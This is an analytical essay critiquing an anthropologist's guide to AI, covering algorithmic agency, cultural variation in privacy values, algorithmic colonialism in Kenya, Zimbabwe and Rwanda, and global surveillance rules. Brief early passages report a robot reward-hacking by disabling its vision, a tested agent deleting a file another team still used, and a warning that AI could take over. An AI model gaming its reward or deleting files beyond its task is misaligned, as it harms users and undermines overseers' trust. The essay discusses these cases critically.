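Royer overgeneralises most seriously when she writes that algorithms "possess no wicked autonomy". She takes the phrase from Seaver without quotation marks and drops his qualifications. Seaver grants that algorithms can produce unexpected results and be hard to manipulate before saying that people can change them or turn them off, "especially" those that filter news or make recommendations. Royer concludes that when algorithms go awry, "we must turn to the makeup of the technical teams" and to the people who lead them.

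This confuses who is responsible for a system with what the system may do unprompted. Royer is right about responsibility. Somebody chose the data, the goal and the launch date, and a company shouldn't be able to blame its software. But a man whose dog bites a stranger is responsible even if he never told it to bite, and knowing that doesn't tell us whether the dog will bite again. In Royer's own example of reward hacking, a cleaning robot switches off its vision, which its designer didn't ask it to do. She also describes the work of Iyad Rahwan, who studies machines' behaviour directly because it is hard to foresee from their code.

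Brad's playlist program went through several rounds of human listening before most users heard the result, but an AI agent with internet access can take many steps before anyone looks. In Gray Swan's tests, one agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a file another team was still using. Somebody had given it the power to delete files and is responsible for doing so. But interviewing that person, or the people who built the model, would not show how often the agent would delete such a file, or whether it would stop if told the file was in use. To find out, a tester has to run the agent again and watch what it does.

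Anthropologists have also become more willing to say that machines share in agency, meaning the capacity to change the world around us. Cearns reports that people in relationships with AI companions talk of "training" their partners, and that these people also change how they themselves communicate and form attachments. In her research on a British local authority that used software to flag children at risk, people disagreed about whether it should inform or replace social workers' decisions. Fieldworkers therefore need to find out at each site how much of the decision is left to the software. Seaver says that anyone who can't see a human in the loop should "look for a bigger loop", but the people in that loop may not want to stay there. Lowrie (2018), who did fieldwork among data scientists in Moscow, writes in *Algorithms and Automation* that many builders of such systems don't seem particularly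 concerned with keeping them under human control.

Royer ends the guide by setting anthropology against "the techno-dystopian view that AI will spell the end of humanity". She doesn't argue against that view and says only that anthropology can remind us what it means to be human. In 2020 it was reasonable to give priority to harms that were already happening, but that priority was no evidence that later systems would be safe. Seaver, moreover, tells anthropologists to refuse the job of defending the human against the machine, because accepting it concedes that the machines are purely technical.

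Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has publicly warned that AI systems could take over from people. He worries partly that training rewards systems for high scores, which may not match what people want. Royer took her cleaning robot example from a paper Christiano co-wrote, so she accepts the mechanism he worries about, but she dismisses the fear of catastrophe without saying why that mechanism would stay harmless. Fieldwork can't confirm or refute his warning, which is one expert's forecast, but fieldworkers could find out whether employees who notice a model gaming its tests report it, and whether their managers then delay the release.

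## Local values, global inequality and common rules

Fieldworkers can describe how people in one place live with an AI system. Royer also wants builders to respect each society's understanding of the world, so she has to explain what she means by a society's culture and how much cultures differ.

### What counts as culture

Royer cautions that culture changes all the time, that people within any group differ, and that culture is never the only reason for what they do. She warns against sentences that begin "all Americans believe that". Much of this comes from Hagerty and Rubinov's *Global AI Ethics* (2019), which defines culture as a changing repertoire of shared understandings, inseparable from history, politics and economics. Shared understandings can include disagreements, such as Americans' long argument about immigration.

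People sometimes blame culture for problems that have other causes. Hagerty and Rubinov describe a doctor in California who was treating a recent immigrant from Mexico. The man and his four-year-old son both had HIV, and he kept missing the boy's appointments. The doctor asked an anthropologist which cultural beliefs were keeping him away, and learned that the father drove a bus for low pay and couldn't afford the time off. In Venezuela, officials blamed "indigenous culture" for a deadly cholera epidemic after their own ministry had failed to respond properly. A company could make the same mistake by blaming culture when people reject its app because their broadband is slow.

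Royer presents two translation cases together, but they need different remedies. In one, Facebook's software missed the Burmese word *kalar*, which Buddhist extremists used as a slur for the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. By her account, the word also roughly means beans or chickpeas. A filter that deleted every post containing it would also delete recipes, so Facebook needed people who could tell from the rest of a post which meaning the writer intended.

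In the Brazilian case, where the button said *curtir*, "to enjoy", Royer says people's reluctance to click it made news of the murders harder to spread. She doesn't explain how this happened, but Hagerty and Rubinov do. Two anthropologists, Rodrigo Ochigame and James Holston, studied an Indigenous group in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul that was trying to win back land from agribusinesses and relied on Facebook to reach the public. Many users thought the group's posts about militia attacks and funerals were important but wouldn't click "enjoy", so Facebook's algorithm treated the posts as unpopular and made them less visible.

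The case only partly supports Royer's point about local meaning. A better word would probably have helped, but English speakers may also hesitate to "like" a funeral. The engineers had used a sign of pleasure to measure importance, a mistake they could have made in any language.

### How much privacy varies

Royer claims that what people mean by privacy, fairness and wellbeing depends on the society they live in. Hagerty and Rubinov give examples for privacy. Dutch families eat dinner behind uncurtained windows, which surprises American visitors. Someone who grew up in China is more likely to think of privacy as belonging to the family than to the individual. Europeans talk about "data protection" where Americans say "privacy". These examples are plausible, but they come close to the national generalisations that Hagerty and Rubinov warn against.

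The review's evidence on AI is also thin. Microsoft paid for the work, and the researchers had only nine weeks to cover more than 800 articles and books in over a dozen languages. They found so little research on AI's social effects that they reasoned partly from the effects of mobile phones, social media and CCTV. Their conclusion that AI will affect regions very differently is therefore a forecast, and they call for fieldwork to investigate it.

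Royer writes that 87% of Germans favoured strict privacy laws, against 29% of Americans, and cites Pew Research Center's *The American-Western European Values Gap*. That report has no finding on privacy laws. Its 87% figure for Germany is the share of Germans who said society should accept homosexuality, and its 29% is the share of American liberals who called religion very important in their lives. The privacy figures may come from another survey, but the Pew report doesn't justify repeating them.

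A later Pew survey gives better evidence of a difference between the two countries. It found that 85% of Germans trusted European data-privacy standards over American ones, while only 49% of Americans trusted their own (Smith, 2014, *Americans, Germans clash on US-EU trade standards*). The survey measured trust in standards, not support for strict laws, and it followed the news that American spies had listened to Angela Merkel's phone calls. Germans also trusted European food-safety standards more than Americans trusted theirs, by 94% to 67%, so part of the privacy gap probably reflects a general faith in European regulators. But the German Marshall Fund's *Digital Trends* reports that Americans worry more than Germans about digital problems, including privacy, perhaps because Germans think their laws protect them.

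Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, tested preferences more directly. They asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to imagine using AI in medicine, banking or education. Each person chose 11 times between two systems, each with four ethical features from a list of eleven. The researchers then estimated how much each feature influenced the choices. If a system offered privacy in place of a feature with no influence, the odds that a German would choose it rose by about 26%. The increase was about 45% in Australia and 8% in China. The American figure was close to the German one, so this study shows little sign of the contrast between the two countries. Neither figure differed significantly from the average of all four countries.

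The Chinese result calls for some caution because the researchers recruited their Chinese participants through a different website. These participants also gave most features less weight, which can happen when people answer less consistently. But inconsistency alone would not explain why privacy, the top feature overall, ranked well below fairness and transparency in China.

Nationality also explained less than one might expect. Carroll and colleagues found that sorting people into four groups by their choices fitted the data better than a model based on country and type of system. The largest group, 47% of the sample, showed no clear preference except that somebody should be responsible for the system. Some of them may just have been clicking through the survey. If the groups are real, they fit Royer's general account of culture better than her comparisons between nations. The experiment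 can't test her claim about meaning, because two people may both prefer a fair lending system but disagree about which loans it should refuse.

### Algorithmic colonialism

Disagreements about values matter more when people in one country build a system and people in another have to live with it. Algorithmic colonialism is the claim that foreign-owned digital systems repeat colonial patterns of extraction and control. Royer takes the term from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury and much of the argument from Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who writes about AI in Africa.

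The main example is lending by mobile phone in Kenya. The apps gave poor Kenyans quick access to short-term loans, but Royer reports that many borrowers are now permanently in debt. Kenyans used to borrow from relatives and acquaintances, who judged them by their reputation and could agree to wait for repayment, whereas the apps rely on an impersonal score. Much of the profit goes abroad. According to Royer, the British company Vodafone owns 40% of Safaricom, the phone company that dominates mobile money in Kenya, and the Kenyan government owns 35%.

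Royer mixes two separate complaints, one about foreign ownership of lenders and one about borrowers' debt. If Kenyans owned every lender and the terms stayed the same, borrowers would be just as deep in debt. Foreign ownership affects where the profits go and may make a lender harder to regulate, but the Kenyan government's own stake could also make it reluctant to act. Royer doesn't say how many borrowers are trapped or how they managed before. Lending within families was flexible, but it can't have helped people much if their relatives had no money.

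The case of CloudWalk, a Chinese facial recognition company, fits the colonial comparison better. According to Royer, Zimbabwe's government agreed, without consulting the public, to send the company data on millions of faces so that its system would work better on darker skin. A foreign company thus improved its product with raw material that Zimbabweans supplied.

The deal also complicates the demand for fairer algorithms. If a system recognises white faces better than black ones, adding more black faces to its data is an obvious way to reduce the bias, but it can also make the system better at tracking black people. Being absent from the data can harm people too. Hagerty and Rubinov cite an estimate that an average household in Mozambique produces no digital data points, while an American household can produce one every six seconds. They fear that developers will overlook the needs of people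 who produce so little data.

Data sovereignty, the claim that a people or nation should govern the data about it, is a response to both problems. Royer presents it mainly as an Indigenous demand. She cites Maggie Walter, who found that Australia's official statistics on Indigenous people concentrate on disadvantage and dysfunction, and that little Indigenous-owned data exists to counter them. If Indigenous people chose the questions, they could also record what they value.

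Royer defines data sovereignty by the laws and governance of the nation where the data is collected, but "nation" can mean a state or a people. If it means a state, Zimbabwe's government was exercising data sovereignty when it dealt with CloudWalk. Indigenous groups often make their claims against a state, so Royer needs "nation" to mean a people. But then somebody has to decide who speaks for a people whose members disagree, and she gives no example of a community that has settled this.

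### Kigali's start-ups

Royer's University of Cambridge page describes her later fieldwork in Kigali, where several groups pursue their own aims. Their activities do not fit easily into a story of foreigners taking value out of Africa. The Rwandan state uses technology to project the image of a reconciled and prosperous nation, which attracts donors and investors. Donors and the state fund programmes that are supposed to teach young people a "start-up mindset", and young middle-class Rwandans use these programmes to move up socially. Members of a global tech elite use political connections to build businesses and extract value.

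Other accounts support parts of this picture. TechCabal, an African technology publication, also describes government agencies and support organisations funded by non-profits as central to Kigali's technology scene. *Building a Services Hub?*, a study of Rwanda's development strategy, traces the country's emphasis on services to its domestic politics.

Royer's *'In Kigali, life is expensive'* (2024) describes divisions among Rwandans themselves. As prices rose, founders let staff go and gave up their shared offices. Shema, whose start-up sold educational technology, found that schools had little money left for it. He blamed the city's rich young people, who studied abroad and came back to make policy without knowing how most Rwandans lived. Founders from richer countries could withstand the fall in the Rwandan franc.

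This account still includes foreign extraction, but donors also bring money in, the government seeks foreign investors, and some of the people who gain most are Rwandans. A limit on foreign ownership would not address Shema's complaint. Royer had already noted in the guide that foreign technology can strengthen local governments, but in Kigali the government was one of the main actors. The comparison is limited because a middle-class founder has more choices than a poor borrower or someone whose face ends up in a database.

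### Common rules and surveillance

Royer wants AI to develop according to local norms, but she also wants global standards that would prevent oppression. These aims can conflict. The Saudi government set up a service that texted a man when a woman under his guardianship left the country, and critics objected to it because it followed the country's rules so closely. Manal al-Sharif, a Saudi activist, told her Twitter followers whenever her husband received one of the messages. Saudis did not all share one view of the service, so someone would have to decide whose norms count before a developer could follow local norms.

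Royer takes her solution from a 2020 paper on cooperation between cultures by Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues. She reports their view that misunderstanding and mistrust are often bigger obstacles to cooperation than fundamental differences. For instance, when a set of principles from Beijing included China's goal of AI leadership, commentators read this as a claim to dominance and paid less attention to what the document had in common with Western ones. Countries can therefore agree on practical rules for different reasons. One government might ban weapons that choose their own targets because it finds them degrading, and another because it fears accidents.

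This works when the parties want the same result. Royer cites a treaty banning nuclear weapons as a precedent, but if she means the 2017 United Nations treaty, no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

People with different attitudes to surveillance could still agree on some rules for it. During the SARS outbreak of 2003, Singapore put 8,000 people under home quarantine, with extensive video monitoring, and issued electronic wrist tags to those who broke it. Hagerty and Rubinov report that people complied and that many observers thought the episode increased national pride. In Venezuela, by contrast, activists hacked into the database behind a new national identity card and deleted politicians' accounts. Singaporeans and Venezuelans could still agree that emergency monitoring should end with the emergency, or that people should be able to correct false records. Singaporeans might think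 such rules make a good government more efficient, while Venezuelans might want protection from a bad one.

The approach fails when a government wants to do what the rule would forbid. Royer points to China's use of facial recognition to monitor the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim minority. A ban on tracking people by ethnicity would help them only if the Chinese government obeyed it, and a different justification is unlikely to persuade a government that wants to keep tracking them. The Uighurs would probably not be represented in the negotiations either.

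Public acceptance is a poor guide to local values. Hagerty and Rubinov say surveillance seems to cause little controversy in China and Singapore, but people may keep quiet because complaining is risky. In Kigali, Royer found that people talked about food prices to express political frustrations they couldn't safely state outright. A cleaner called Hope praised the president for saving many people before she said that Rwanda had too many rules. A pollster who asked her one question about the president might have recorded only the praise.

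A common rule is also hard to apply when people disagree about the facts. Royer gives two accounts of China's social credit system and doesn't reconcile them. Early in the guide, she calls it a "social ranking system" that can take away citizens' rights, and mentions it alongside the monitoring of the Uighurs. Later, she complains that Western media have demonised it. She says it mainly targets fraud and corruption in local government, and that the United States also has blacklists and mass surveillance.

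Hagerty and Rubinov mostly support the later one. When they wrote, China had no single national score, and the system did not use facial recognition or AI. Most Chinese people seemed to approve of it, but there were few accounts from blacklisted people, who would know most about its harms. The comparison with America may show that some Western critics are hypocrites, but it doesn't make either country's blacklists acceptable.

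A standard against oppression will sometimes have to overrule a local norm. Hagerty and Rubinov accept that some value systems cause profound suffering, but neither they nor Royer explains how to decide which norms to overrule. Human rights would be an obvious basis, and Royer mentions the United Nations declaration on Indigenous rights with approval. She would then have to defend those rights against governments that reject them, even if others accept them for different reasons.

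### Values as things to measure

Schmer-Galunder thinks cultural sensitivity is too small an aim. A culturally sensitive engineer would find out what a society values and adjust the system to match. She objects that this engineer still assumes that people's behaviour reveals their values, that researchers can turn those values into numbers, and that a machine should maximise the numbers. In her view, these assumptions come from one culture. An engineer who used the results from Carroll and colleagues to give privacy a large weight in Australia and a small one in China would adjust the numbers without questioning the assumptions.

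Royer uses the anthropologist Marcel Mauss's work on gifts to show what numerical data can leave out. If a friend gives you a present and you immediately give back something of equal value, you have turned the gift into a purchase. If you wait, you remain obliged to each other in the meantime. A record of what each person gave would look the same either way. Kenyan lending apps may leave out something similar, since a loan from a cousin was also part of a relationship.

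Her other main example is eighteenth-century Germany, where foresters replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Timber production rose, but the undergrowth and much of the wildlife disappeared, the soil deteriorated, and after several generations the forests began to die. Schmer-Galunder fears that AI will damage whatever its targets leave out. The example is a strong warning against using a single narrow measure, but a weaker argument against measurement itself, because a forester who had tracked the soil's condition might have noticed the problem sooner.

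Royer admits that anthropologists served colonial administrations, imposed categories on people who had no say in them, and mistook one culture's logic for a universal one. She compares researchers who now try to align AI with human values to the anthropologists of 1920, who were confident in their methods and mostly unaware of the harm they did. She argues that anthropology is useful because anthropologists have spent much of the past century facing up to those failures.

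This is a fair argument, but Royer doesn't always follow it in her own paper. She describes people's attachment to chatbots as a "cargo cult", after Melanesian islanders who built imitation airstrips in the hope that American supply planes would return. She says the islanders reasoned logically from what they had seen, yet she still uses them as a symbol of confusion. She also contrasts a Western idea of the person with Indigenous American, Papua New Guinean and African ones in about a sentence each, which is close to the kind of list she warns against.

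The practical objection is that builders still need something to measure. A bank has to approve or refuse each loan, and if it won't put a number on the risk, it has to rely on a loan officer's hunch. Schmer-Galunder concedes much of this. She calls fieldwork an impractical alternative, accepts that a system with a target needs some stand-in for what people value, and describes her conclusion as "not a roadmap but a reorientation". She accepts optimising delivery routes but objects to treating care, friendship or identity in the same way. She also wants the communities concerned to have more say over what their values mean.

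Lending falls somewhere in between. A Kenyan regulator could count how many people take out a new loan to repay an old one, and restrict lenders whose customers do it often. Borrowers could help decide what else to count. These measures wouldn't require anyone to quantify what a loan from a cousin meant, but they wouldn't bring those loans back either.
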